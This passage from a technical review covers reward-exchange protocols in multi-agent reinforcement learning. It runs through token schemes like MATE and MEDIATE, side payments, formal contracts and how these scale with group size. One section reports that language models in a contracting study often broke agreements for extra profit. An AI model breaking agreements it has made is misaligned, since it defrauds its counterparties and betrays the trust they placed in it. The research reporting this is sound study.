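| 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 1.5 | −3.5 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | −3 | +1 |
| 8 | −7 | +1 |

In the two-agent game, theft doesn't benefit the thief at any x above 1/3. In the four-agent game, it becomes beneficial again once x reaches 2, because the victim then accepts the token and the thief gets everything it would have got for a coin of its own.

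### What the experiments found

Phan and colleagues tested token sizes of x = 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 in Coin with four agents and Harvest with twelve, with 20 runs each. In Coin, only x = 1 worked well. With any other value, agents earned less in total than random agents, though still more than naive learners. At 0.5 and 2, they took their own coins more often than random agents did. This fits the calculation, in which both values lie right at the edge of the range where taking another agent's coin brings no net gain.

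*MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven token values from 0 to 8 in Coin, with five runs each. Small and large tokens both failed, and a value of 1 worked well with two, four and six agents. With more agents, 1.5 did best and the usable range became narrower. Phan and colleagues did not test 1.5, so the two studies are consistent. In the four-agent calculation, 1.5 also deters theft more than any other value in the table.

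The calculation doesn't explain why large tokens fail with two agents. Phan and colleagues argue that a single agent can use large tokens to "bribe" the others to move elsewhere and then collect the coins itself. This fits the four-agent calculation, where a victim accepts a token worth at least as much as its loss. With two agents, however, the thief also loses the victim's request, which is worth more than the coin.

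One possible explanation is that coin rewards are too small compared with large tokens. At x = 8, an agent gets 16 for doing nothing and 17 for taking its own coin, while a change in the other agent's value estimates can make several tokens appear or disappear. The value estimates also come to include the tokens, so the larger the tokens, the less a coin affects whether an agent sends a request. Nobody has tested this.

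In Harvest, a wider range of token values worked well, with 0.5, 1 and 2 giving the best efficiency, equality and sustainability. At 0.25, agents couldn't compensate each other for leaving apples alone, and they did worse than LIO on all three measures. At 4, equality fell below that of random agents, though the group remained more efficient than under LIO. Phan and colleagues suggest that agents near others preferred to reward each other for doing nothing, while agents with no neighbours collected the apples greedily, which would explain the low equality.

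They conclude that the highest positive reward is a good value for the token size x. This works in Coin because a victim loses twice what a thief gains. If the victim lost less than 1, a token of 1 would make it accept every theft.

### Two agents need equal tokens

Altmann and colleagues also tested equal and unequal token sizes in the two-agent Coin game. Agents cooperated most when both used 1 or both used 2, and least when both used 0.25. They cooperated less when one used 1 and the other used 2, and less still as the values moved further apart.

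The same kind of calculation explains this if each agent's responses are the size of its own token. The table shows what each agent gains by taking the other's coin instead of doing nothing:

| Token values (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2, 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 2 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.25, 4 | −11 | +0.75 |

An agent's incentive to behave well comes from the tokens its partner sends. An agent with a large token can also use it to get its partner to accept bad behavior. In the last row, agent 2 can steal profitably while agent 1 has an incentive to leave agent 2's coins alone. Altmann and colleagues call this a manipulative form of cooperation.

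### MEDIATE: tokens from value estimates

If the right token size depends on the game and all agents need the same size, agents that set their own tokens have to both find the right size and agree on it. In MEDIATE, each agent adjusts its own token, and the agents then agree on the average and use it in the MATE protocol.

Each agent starts with a token of 0.1. During an epoch of ten episodes, it averages its value estimates over each episode and takes the median of the ten averages. It then compares this median, V_new, with the previous epoch's, V_old:

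new token = max(0, old token + 0.1 · (V_new − V_old)/V_old · |r_min|),

where r_min is the lowest environment reward the agent has received so far. In Coin, r_min is −2. If the median rises from 10 to 11, the token grows by 0.1 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.02. It grows by the same amount if the median falls from −20 to −22, so a token can also grow because things are getting worse. (The algorithm sets the first V_old to 0, so the first update needs a special case that the paper doesn't describe.)

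Altmann and colleagues want the token to stay in proportion to the value estimates, so that agents accept and reject requests at a reasonable rate. In the 2025 conference version, Altmann, Winter and colleagues add that tokens based on these estimates push agents towards cooperative strategies, much as a shared value function would. But the rule doesn't measure whether agents are cooperating or whether they gain by stealing. If the estimates grow gradually from V_start to V_end, the token grows by about 0.1 · |r_min| · ln(V_end/V_start). In Coin, the estimates would have to grow about 90-fold for the token to reach 1. The final token therefore depends heavily on how close to zero the estimates were at the start, which has little to do with the game's incentives.

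### Agreeing on an average in secret

A token reveals something about its owner's value estimates, so the agents use additive secret sharing to calculate the average without showing each other their tokens. Suppose three agents have tokens of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5. Each splits its token into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Piece for agent 1 | Piece for agent 2 | Piece for agent 3 | Token |
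|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From agent 1** | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **From agent 2** | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| **From agent 3** | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| **Sum each agent announces** | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | |

The announced sums add up to 3.0, so every agent can work out that the average is 1.0. Agent 1 learns that the other two tokens add up to 2.4, but not how large each one is. With only two agents, however, each could calculate the other's token from the average and its own.

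In Harvest, agents can only reach those nearby. They label their sums and pass them on over several steps until everyone has them.

The average is correct only if every piece arrives. If agent 1's piece for agent 3 gets lost, the sums add up to 2.2 and the average comes out as 0.73. An agent can also enter any number, and the secrecy makes a false one hard to detect. Altmann and colleagues haven't tested MEDIATE with lost messages or dishonest agents, and recommend doing so.

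MEDIATE has two variants, which differ in how the agents continue after they have agreed. In the isolated variant, MEDIATE-I, each agent uses the average in its exchanges but keeps adjusting its own token. In the synchronised variant, MEDIATE-S, each agent replaces its own token with the average before adjusting it further. If agent 1's next adjustment is +0.02, its own token becomes 0.62 in the isolated variant and 1.02 in the synchronised one.

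In both the isolated and the synchronised variant, the average token changes by the mean of the adjustments. For the same adjustments, the variants can differ only if a token hits the floor of zero or if some agents don't get all the sums. Altmann and colleagues found the isolated variant better in Coin with two and four agents, and the synchronised one better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each case, the better variant settled on the smaller token. They ran each setting eight times, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

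### How MEDIATE performed

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Coin with two and four agents, at least one variant matched or outperformed MATE with x = 1. The tokens settled at values above 1 within about 1,000 epochs. Altmann and colleagues also tested AutoMATE, in which agents adjust their tokens but don't average them. In four-agent Coin, its tokens reached about the same size as those of the isolated variant, but its agents cooperated less. This supports the finding that tokens need to be equal.

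They then compared the methods in three harder settings: two-agent Coin with all rewards divided by ten, six-agent Coin, and Harvest, also with six agents. The table shows the own-coin rate for Coin and the efficiency for Harvest:

| Method | Coin, 6 agents | Rescaled Coin, 2 agents | Harvest, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 0.16 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 1220 ± 25 |
| Gifting, zero-sum | 0.16 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 1230 ± 20 |
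| Gifting, budget | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.54 ± 0.03 | 1232 ± 23 |
| LIO | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 1192 ± 20 |
| MATE, x = 1 | 0.39 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.01 | 1177 ± 20 |
| AutoMATE | 0.18 ± 0.09 | 0.86 ± 0.08 | 1204 ± 35 |
| MEDIATE-I | 0.41 ± 0.16 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 1232 ± 17 |
| MEDIATE-S | 0.50 ± 0.16 | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 1212 ± 20 |

MEDIATE's advantage is clearest in rescaled Coin. Dividing all rewards by ten while keeping the token at 1 is like using a token of 10 in the ordinary game, so MATE was bound to do poorly. But MEDIATE's starting token of 0.1 corresponds to 1 in the ordinary game, which is already a good value. The result doesn't show that the agents found a suitable token, since they may have kept the one they started with. A fixed token of 0.1 would have been the natural comparison.

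MEDIATE-S had the highest average in six-agent Coin, but its range contains MATE's entire range. The comparison also used x = 1 for MATE, although 1.5 had worked better with six agents in the sweep.

The Harvest results show no clear difference between MEDIATE and naive learning. Naive learning averaged 1220 ± 25 and MEDIATE-I averaged 1232 ± 17, so their ranges overlap almost entirely. Budget gifting reached the same average as MEDIATE-I. As in the MATE experiments with six agents, there was little for tokens to improve. MEDIATE's tokens may also have been too small to matter. The lowest reward in this game is the time penalty, which Altmann and colleagues give as 0.1 per step, so even doubling the value estimates raises the token by only 0.01. MATE with x = 1 did slightly worse than naive learning, which suggests that a large token can do harm where agents would cooperate anyway.

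### MEDIATE with quantum learners

*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* repeated the comparison in January 2026 with Q-learners that estimate values with a small quantum circuit instead of a neural network. The circuits were simulated on ordinary computers. Pairs of agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, in which hunting together yields the highest reward but hunting alone yields less than foraging. Each method ran with 15 random seeds.

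In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with a fixed token of 1 cooperated with each other in more than 87% of rounds, compared with 73 to 83% for the MEDIATE variants. The tokens derived by MEDIATE settled near 0.7 in all three games. All the token protocols that used the temporal-difference test still did much better than learners without communication.

The study shows that these protocols don't depend on one type of learner, but it tested them only with two agents and two actions. In a separate test on Harvest, quantum agents of several designs did worse than an ordinary neural network, and often worse than a random policy. That test compared learners rather than token protocols, so it doesn't show how tokens work in larger games.

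### SI-MATE: tokens from the group's progress

*Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026) presents SI-MATE, a protocol in which the size of the token can change at every step. Agents tell their neighbours the exact result of their temporal-difference test. Each agent adds up these results, including its own, and calculates Δ, the change in the total since the previous step. When an agent has just earned a positive reward, it sends its neighbours a token worth Δ if Δ is zero or more. If Δ is negative, it punishes itself by adding αΔ to its own reward, where α is 2 in the experiments.

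In four-agent Coin, suppose value estimates are flat and nothing happened in the previous step. An agent that takes its own coin raises the group's total reward by 1, so it sends a token of 1 to each neighbour and keeps its reward of 1. If it takes another agent's coin, the total falls by 1 and it punishes itself by 2, which leaves it with 1 − 2 = −1. If it does nothing, it gets 0. The agent's reward therefore matches its effect on the group's total. Without the self-punishment, it would get 1 for a coin of either colour, because it sends no request after a theft and its victim has nothing to reject.

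The experiment supports this. Over five trials in four-agent Coin, SI-MATE was about 50% more efficient than MATE with x = 1 and learned faster, but without self-punishment its agents didn't learn to cooperate. It was only slightly better than MATE with x hand-tuned to 1.5. Its main benefit is that x doesn't need tuning, although α still has to be chosen. In the example, any α above 1 makes theft worse than doing nothing, and multiplying all rewards by the same number doesn't change this threshold.

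SI-MATE has several weaknesses, and five trials in one game are too few to show how much they matter. Because Δ compares consecutive steps, a theft that directly follows another leaves the sum unchanged and goes unpunished. Agents also have to reveal exact numbers, which MATE doesn't require. Finally, a self-interested agent has no reason to punish itself.

### DRIVE: exchanging differences instead of tokens

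A fixed token also fails when the rewards change during training. Altmann and colleagues prove this for the Prisoner's Dilemma by scaling up the rewards until the condition on x no longer holds. They also trained MATE agents with x = 1 while the rewards followed one of four schedules. One schedule gradually increased the rewards to five times their original size, another shrank them to about 2% of it, a third multiplied them by 10 at first and by 13 at the end, and the fourth made them oscillate. MATE kept its level of cooperation only in Harvest under the gradual increase. In the other cases it got much worse, sometimes worse than naive learning.

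The DRIVE protocol has no token size to set. An agent that passes the temporal-difference test sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own average reward in the current epoch and sends back the difference. With two agents, the sender adds the difference to its reward and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. With more agents, each adds the smallest difference it receives and subtracts the smallest it calculates. If all rewards grow tenfold, the differences do too.

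Altmann and colleagues argue that DRIVE swaps the two unequal payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that a lone defector gets −3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The swap holds only if the cooperator has been exploited for the whole epoch. If agent 1 defects and agent 2 sends no request, agent 1's shaped reward is 0 + (agent 2's average − 0), which equals agent 2's average. After a long run of mutual cooperation, that average is still close to −1, about what agent 1 would have got by cooperating, so a single defection barely lowers its reward. Repeated defection gradually lowers it further.

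In the experiments, three of the four schedules had no significant effect on DRIVE. Under the oscillating schedule, cooperation dipped whenever the rewards came close to zero, then recovered. However, a defector that sends no request keeps its full gain.

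## Are these schemes side payments?

Economists studied how players could pay each other to behave well long before anyone tried it with learning agents. Their results help explain which schemes we can expect to work and what assumptions each relies on.

### What a side payment is

A side payment transfers payoff from one player to another and leaves the total unchanged. If player i earns rᵢ in the game and receives θᵢ in net payments, it ends up with rᵢ + θᵢ, and θ₁ + … + θₙ = 0. The payments can depend on what the players do. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call any such zero-sum change to a game's payoffs a contract. They add that such transfers aren't always possible, because an object may be worth much less to the recipient than to an owner who is emotionally attached to it.

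The classic argument for side payments comes from the economist Ronald Coase (1960). Suppose a rancher's extra cattle trample a farmer's crops, and the damage exceeds the profit from those cattle. The farmer can pay the rancher to keep fewer, and both gain. If the law instead makes the rancher pay for the damage, the rancher keeps fewer cattle anyway. As long as bargaining costs nothing, they reach the outcome with the highest combined profit in both cases, and the law only affects who pays whom. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 and benefits the other by 2, which leaves a surplus of 1 to divide.

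### A promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose that before either agent acts, agent 1 promises to pay agent 2 an amount p for cooperating, while agent 1 itself defects. Agent 2 gets −3 + p if it cooperates and −2 if it defects, so it cooperates when p is above 1. Agent 1 gets −p instead of −2, so it gains when p is below 2. At p = 1.5, both get −1.5.

If each agent promises to pay the other 1.5 for cooperating, the payments cancel when both cooperate, and a lone defector pays the cooperator 1.5. Dividing all rewards equally produces the same transfers, and cooperating is dominant under both schemes. Reward sharing is therefore also a side payment, but its size depends on the rewards, and the agents don't have to specify which action earns it.

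The promise must be binding, because agent 1 would save 1.5 by not paying once agent 2 has cooperated. It must also come before agent 2 acts. If the agents choose offers and actions at the same time, as in the action market, an offer can't influence the action it is meant to reward.

### Why binding promises can still fail

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (journal version 2005), found that players who can make binding offers before a game can still reach an inefficient outcome, even with complete information and no cost of contracting. The offers promise payments that depend on what everyone then does. Their examples include public goods, commons and competition between firms. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, trace the problem to the power to commit, which each player can use to reshape the game in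 its own favour.

A small change to the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how. Let a lone defector get 0.5 instead of 0. Mutual cooperation still has the highest total, at −2 compared with −2.5 when one agent defects. However the agents divide that total, at least one of them gets −1 or less. Say this is agent 1. It can replace its offer with three promises:

- It pays agent 2 a reward of 1.1 if agent 2 cooperates while agent 1 defects.
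- It pays agent 2 a reward of 10 if agent 1 itself cooperates.
- It returns anything that agent 2's own promises pay it.

The promise of 10 commits agent 1 to defecting. Agent 2 then gets −1.9 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, so it cooperates. Agent 1 ends up with 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6, which is better than −1. One of the agents can always do this, so no pair of fixed offers that leads to mutual cooperation is stable.

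With the usual reward of 0, the same strategy earns only −1.1. Mutual cooperation can then survive, for instance if each agent promises exactly 1. In general, buying the other's cooperation while defecting is profitable if T − (P − S) > R. Tewolde and colleagues summarise Jackson and Wilkie's result as showing that one-sided commitments cannot produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but by this calculation that depends on the rewards.

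Changing how players offer payments helps. Geffner and colleagues let players pledge transfers only in small, capped steps over several rounds, and the pledging continues only if everyone agrees. A player can therefore shift the incentives in its own favor only slightly before the others can stop. They prove that, starting from a suitable Nash equilibrium, this protocol can reach any division of the highest total payoff that leaves every player better off than at that equilibrium. For two players, *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that taking turns to make offers also supports more efficient outcomes of a certain type than making them simultaneously. All schemes in which agents make offers to each other face some version of this problem, and the safest ones require consent.

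### Coco-Q: calculating the payment

In the action market, the experimenter sets the price. Another approach is to derive the payment from the game itself. The Coco value, short for cooperative-competitive value, does this for two players. It combines the highest total the pair can reach, W, with D, the largest lead over agent 2 that agent 1 can guarantee itself when agent 2 tries to prevent it. The values are

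V₁ = (W + D)/2 and V₂ = (W − D)/2.

In the matrix game from the 2018 action market experiments, the highest total was 4, all of it going to agent 1. Neither agent can guarantee itself a lead, so D = 0 and each should get 2. Agent 1 should therefore pay 2, twice the experiment's fixed price of 1.

Sodomka and colleagues (2013) extended this to two-player Markov games with Coco-Q. In every state, it applies the formula to the current rewards plus the expected future values, and repeats this until the values are consistent. The result specifies what the agents should do and what they should pay.

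Chen, Richley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, extend the idea to more than two players. For each coalition, they calculate how far its total reward can exceed everyone else's when all the others work against it. An agent's value is a weighted average of these figures over the coalitions it belongs to. In a Markov game, HS-S calculates this value by playing out each coalition's contest over the whole future, while Coco-S applies the formula state by state, as Coco-Q does. The two methods agree for two players but can differ for three or more.

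With Coco-S, the payment to agent i in a given state is its value minus the reward it would expect from the cooperative action without a payment. The values and the expected rewards both add up to the highest total, so the payments sum to zero. In an escape room game with three agents, two have to hold a lever and lose 1 each, while the third leaves through the door and earns 10. The total is 8 and each agent's value is 2.67, so the agent at the door pays 7.33 and each agent at the lever receives 3.67.

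The payments also reflect an agent's power to harm the others. In one grid game, three agents head for separate goals worth 100 each, and the game ends as soon as anyone arrives. Agent B starts closest to its goal, so it could finish first and leave the others with nothing. Each of the other two pays B a total of 32 under HS-S, or 44 under Coco-S, so that B lets them arrive as well. It is debatable whether an agent should earn more because it has this power.

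Chen and colleagues computed these results with full knowledge of the game, including every agent's rewards, so the agents are far from independent learners. The method also requires the agents to be bound to take the cooperative action, because the payment alone isn't always enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents have a Coco value of −1 and the payment is 0, so incentives don't change and an agent could still gain 1 by defecting.

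### Formal contracts

A contract can change what agents earn without restricting how they act. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds one stage to the start of a Markov game, in which a designated agent proposes a contract. The contract is a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on states and actions, and it can include a payment for signing. If every agent accepts, the transfers apply for the rest of the game. If anyone refuses, the game goes ahead unchanged. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma example, an agent that defects pays a fine of 1.5 to the other agent, which leads to the same rewards as the two promises of 1.5. Both agents accept because they expect −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

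The main theorem concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, where no agent can gain by changing its policy from any state onwards. This excludes empty threats, such as refusing to clean under a contract that makes cleaning worthwhile. If the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every such equilibrium has the highest possible total reward. The proof proceeds roughly as follows:

1. An agent accepts only if it gets at least what it would get after a refusal. The proposer can therefore get at most the highest total minus what the others would get after a refusal.
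2. Some contract reaches this limit. It penalises every departure from the best joint behaviour and collects the surplus through the signing payment.
3. The proposer gains most from such a contract, so it proposes one, the others accept, and everyone behaves in the best way for the group.

The proposer therefore keeps the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can combine the fine of 1.5 with a signing fee of 1. The other agent then gets −2, the same as if it had refused, and the proposer gets 0, the same as if it had defected alone. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair, and say that limiting the transfers could make the split fairer at the expense of the total reward.

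The theorem has three conditions. All agents must observe the full state. Contracts must be able to specify transfers up to the largest possible return for any combination of state and actions. (If the next state always reveals who deviated, much simpler contracts that depend only on states are enough.) Only one agent may propose contracts. If two agents can propose, one may accept a contract partly to improve what it would get by refusing the other's later proposal, which can lower the total return. As in Jackson and Wilkie's game, letting several players shape the incentives for their own benefit causes problems.

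The experiments used groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents, with five runs each. The researchers wrote a simple form of contract for each game, in which the proposer chooses a single number:

| Game | What triggers the transfer | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, n agents | Defecting | 0 to n |
| Public goods | Each unit not contributed | 0 to 1.2 |
| Harvest | Eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby | 0 to 10 |
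| Cleanup | Each piece of waste removed, paid for by the others | 0 to 0.2 |
| Emergency Merge | A car's distance behind the ambulance at the merge, paid for by the ambulance | 0 to 100 |

In Emergency Merge, an ambulance loses 100 reward for each step of delay, while the cars in front of it lose only 1. The cars could let it pass, but they would lose reward by doing so unless they were compensated.

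Ordinary reinforcement learning with contracts worked well in the simple games but often failed in Harvest and Cleanup. To judge whether a contract is worth proposing, an agent has to know how everyone will behave under it, but early in training no agent behaves sensibly under any contract. MOCA addresses this by using random contracts for the first 90% of the episodes, so that the agents learn to act under each one. It then holds this behaviour fixed and trains them to propose and accept contracts.

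In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, MOCA did at least as well as a single controller trained on the total reward, and often much better, except in the two-agent versions of Harvest and Cleanup. The map in those versions is large enough that the agents hardly compete. In the public goods game with more agents, MOCA did worse than the single controller, but ordinary training with contracts did not. Gifting and selfish training usually did far worse than contracts.

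The single controller is a weaker baseline than it sounds, because the number of joint actions it must choose from grows exponentially with the number of agents. The contracts also contain much of the solution. A fine for eating apples in sparse areas already identifies the harmful behaviour, so the agents only have to find the size of the fine. The experiments therefore show that agents can learn to use a well-designed contract, but not that they can devise one. MOCA's training also counts the votes of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer, so with eight agents a contract could pass without the votes of the other five.

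### Language models that write their own contracts

Large language models can write a contract for a game they haven't trained on. Tewolde and colleagues tested five models released in 2024 and 2025, one of them in two settings, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma (two sellers undercut each other's prices) and a trust game between an investor and a business. Each player proposed a contract, the players voted, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it. The researchers compared contracts with repeated play, reputation (new partners can see a player's history) and mediation (players can let a program with a published plan act for them).

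In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced worse ones.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing a partner's own past rounds | 0.32 | not applicable |
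| Reputation, also showing the past rounds of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 | not applicable |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best in the mixed population. The proposed contracts made cooperation weakly dominant in 94% of cases in the public goods game and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though most models did worse in the trust game. The gains were uneven, and one setting of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14 with contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, so other players must have earned less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and the researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. They ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages across games are more reliable than any single result.

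Agents could not break these contracts, because the program applied the payments automatically. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) studied contracts in ordinary language, which agents negotiate in an uncertain environment and then decide whether to honour. Language models reached efficient contracts when uncertainty was low, but when it was high they often agreed on inefficient or impossible terms and did worse than simple rules. They also frequently violated contracts for extra profit, even when the terms were easy to meet. For now, the success of contracts among language models seems to depend heavily on automatic enforcement.

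### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | Total preserved? | Conditional on behaviour? | Consent | Timing | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Yes | No, only on rewards | Both agents, in trades and swaps | Before or during an episode; lasts afterwards | Market function |
| Action payments | Yes | Yes, on a named action | Payer only; the other agent can't refuse | Same step as the action | Market function |
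| Learned weights | Yes | Not directly, though weights can change with the state | Giver only | Every step in LToS, every few training steps in D3C | Each agent's learning algorithm |
| Tokens in MATE | No | On whether the sender is better or worse off | Recipient can reject, but the token still counts | After every step | Each recipient |
| Formal contracts | Yes | Yes, on states and actions | Every agent | Before the game | Environment |

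Shares, action payments, learned weights and contracts are all side payments by the definition above. When the price in an action market is negative, the payment goes the other way, but it still comes out of another agent's reward. A share can work even when nobody knows which actions are harmful, since it depends only on the rewards. A contract requires that knowledge but leaves each agent's own reward almost intact, so the agent can still learn from that reward.

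Tokens are not side payments because the sender creates them. With x = 1, two cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma who send and accept each other's thanks each have a shaped reward of 1 instead of −1. The tokens add 4 per round to the pair's total, although moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises their environment reward by only 2. If the tokens were money, someone outside the game would have to pay more than the improvement is worth to the pair. A rejection takes x from the agent that sent the request and gives it to nobody. DRIVE is an exception when there are only two agents, because its exchanges then leave the total reward unchanged.

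Theoretical results on side payments assume that players divide a fixed total, so they don't apply to MATE. An agent's tokens are closer to praise or blame, which can change what others do without the agent giving up any of its own reward.

### Why learn from a reward that others have changed?

A selfish agent that wants as much environment reward as possible would seem to do better by ignoring what others add to or subtract from the reward it learns from. Christoffersen and colleagues reply that agents maximise their reward as modified by the contract, so they cannot break it. *Stochastic Market Games* similarly treats the environment as a trusted party that checks the conditions of a trade. Phan and colleagues observe that earlier incentive schemes assume agents learn from the rewards they are sent, and their own protocol still relies on this.

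Whether these replies succeed depends on what the reward stands for. If it is something the agent really receives, such as money, energy or computing time that its owner can use, the agent can't escape a payment by ignoring it. A defector that has to pay 1.5 is 1.5 poorer, and leaving the payment out of its training only makes it misjudge its own situation. The payment system enforces the deal, as a bank or a court would.

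But the reward can also be just a training signal, a number that the agent's designer chooses to include. In that case, the designers face a choice of their own. Suppose two designers can each train their agent on an equal division of the rewards or on its own environment reward, and no real transfer takes place. An agent trained on the equal division always cooperates, and one trained on its own reward defects. The environment rewards are:

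| | Designer 2 uses the shared reward | Designer 2 uses its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer 1 uses the shared reward** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Designer 1 uses its own reward** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Altering the training signal solves the Prisoner's Dilemma for the agents but leaves their designers in one, because each designer does better by ignoring the alterations. The tests of MATE with deviators point to the same weakness, since a deviator only has to leave some or all of the tokens out of its reward.

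If one company owns all the agents, as with a fleet of warehouse robots, it has no reason to cheat. It could train them on their total reward instead, but partial sharing or local tokens may be easier to learn from. If the agents have different owners, the owners can make real payments. This suits shares, action payments and contracts, which redistribute existing reward, but tokens would need a sponsor. If real payments are impossible, designers could agree to use the shared reward on condition that they can inspect each other's training, and end the arrangement if anyone ignores it. Repeated dealings could support this agreement, as they do tit-for-tat, provided that the designers can tell when someone has stopped taking part.

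None of the multi-agent learning experiments described above tests any of these arrangements between separate owners. In all of them, the experimenter's code adds the altered reward for every agent except the deliberate deviators. The experiments therefore show what agents do once their designers have accepted the scheme. The evidence from Sajja and Zimmermann suggests that agents free to break an agreement often will.

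## What happens as the number of agents grows

Most experiments on exchanging reward involve two to sixteen agents. Exchange gets harder in a larger group because each agent may have more offers to choose from and more messages to send, and its reward may reflect its own behaviour less clearly. Someone also has to keep track of more deals and get more agents to accept them.

### Choices per agent

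In a market without limits, each agent could offer every other agent a separate payment for any one action, or make no offer. With N agents and |A| environment actions each, an agent chooses among |A| · (|A| + 1)ᴺ⁻¹ combinations of action and offers, a number that grows exponentially with N.

*Stochastic Market Games* avoids this by restricting the offers. In its action market, an agent can make an offer to only one other agent per step, which leaves |A| + (N − 1)|A|² choices. The single offer per step in its shareholder market gives 2N|A|. With five environment actions, this gives:

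| Agents | Action market, unrestricted | Action market, one offer | Shareholder market, one offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 1,080 | 80 | 40 |
| 8 | about 1.4 million | 180 | 80 |
| 16 | about 2.4 trillion | 380 | 160 |

Phan and colleagues later called the market approach intractable for large and complex settings because the number of actions grows exponentially. The number does grow exponentially in the unrestricted market, but it grows only linearly in the markets used in the 16-agent experiments.

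Even when the number of actions grows only linearly with the number of agents, agents take much longer to learn which offers are worthwhile. An agent that explores at random makes any given offer, such as paying a particular agent to wait, on average once in 6 steps with two agents and once in 76 steps with sixteen.

Limiting agents to one offer per step also restricts which deals they can make. In a public goods game where contributions double and 16 agents split the result, contributing costs an agent 0.875 and gives each of the others 0.125. Seven agents paying the same contributor could only break even, so at least eight have to pay for all of them to gain. Since each agent can make only one offer, the group can pay for at most two contributions per step. A group of four can also pay for two, but that is enough for half its members to contribute, compared with an eighth in the group of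 16. Each agent would also prefer that the others pay.

*Stochastic Market Games* mentions offers to whole groups of agents as another way to limit the choices. If every offer went to everyone, each agent would have 30 choices regardless of group size. But it would have to pay the price to everyone who performed the action, including those who would have done so anyway.

The other schemes add fewer choices. Gifting adds one action, and tokens add none because agents send them by a fixed rule. An LToS agent with three neighbours sets four fractions, however large the group. Each LIO agent's incentive function grows with the group, since it takes in everyone else's actions and outputs a reward for each of them. LIO agents earned nothing on average in Jungle, where 20 agents moved around. Yi and colleagues say this happened because agents couldn't tell each other apart as their neighbours changed,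 and because it was difficult to model all the others at once.

### Messages

In MATE, an agent may send a request and a response to each of the other agents and receive the same from them, so it handles up to 4(N − 1) messages per step. LIO and gifting need 2(N − 1), because agents don't send responses. DRIVE needs as many messages as MATE, but its messages contain actual rewards instead of a fixed token.

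Every message has a sender and a receiver, so a MATE group sends up to 2N(N − 1) messages in total. If each agent has only three neighbours, the total is 6N:

| Agents | Messages each agent handles, all neighbours | Group total, all neighbours | Group total, three neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| 12 | 44 | 264 | 72 |
| 100 | 396 | 19,800 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 3,996 | about 2 million | 6,000 |

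Phan and colleagues expect neighbourhoods to be much smaller than the group in practice, which would make the worst case irrelevant. That depends on how crowded the agents are. In Harvest, an agent's neighbours are the agents it can see, and the games with 6 and 12 agents used the same map. If agents spread out in the same way in both games, each has more than twice as many neighbours in the larger one. The number of neighbours stays constant only if the map grows with the group or a rule fixes the number. In Jungle, for example, an agent's neighbours are always the three nearest agents.

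Some local schemes also need coordination across the whole group. In Harvest, MEDIATE agents have to pass on the announced sums of all N agents before any agent can calculate the average token. LToS agents exchange information only with their neighbours, but they all have to train on experiences from the same moments, so Yi and colleagues give every agent the same random seed.

A MATE agent's shaped reward isn't complete until the responses arrive. Phan and colleagues assume that the whole exchange happens within a single step, but they note that real networks have delays and that late tokens might require agents to remember what each token was for.

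### The learning signal

With more neighbours, MATE's tokens depend less on what an agent does. The protocol adds the largest request and the smallest response to an agent's reward. In a big neighbourhood, some neighbour nearly always has a good step and sends a request, so the largest request is nearly always x. Some neighbour also nearly always has a bad step and rejects, so the smallest response is nearly always −x. The two cancel, and Phan and colleagues note that an agent whose tokens always cancel adapts like a naive learner.

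To get an idea of the size of the effect, suppose that each neighbour has a 5% chance per step of a setback that has nothing to do with the agent and that a token can't make up for. The agent's own behaviour can change the smallest response only when no neighbour has such a setback:

| Neighbours | Steps in which the agent's behaviour can change the response |
|---|---|
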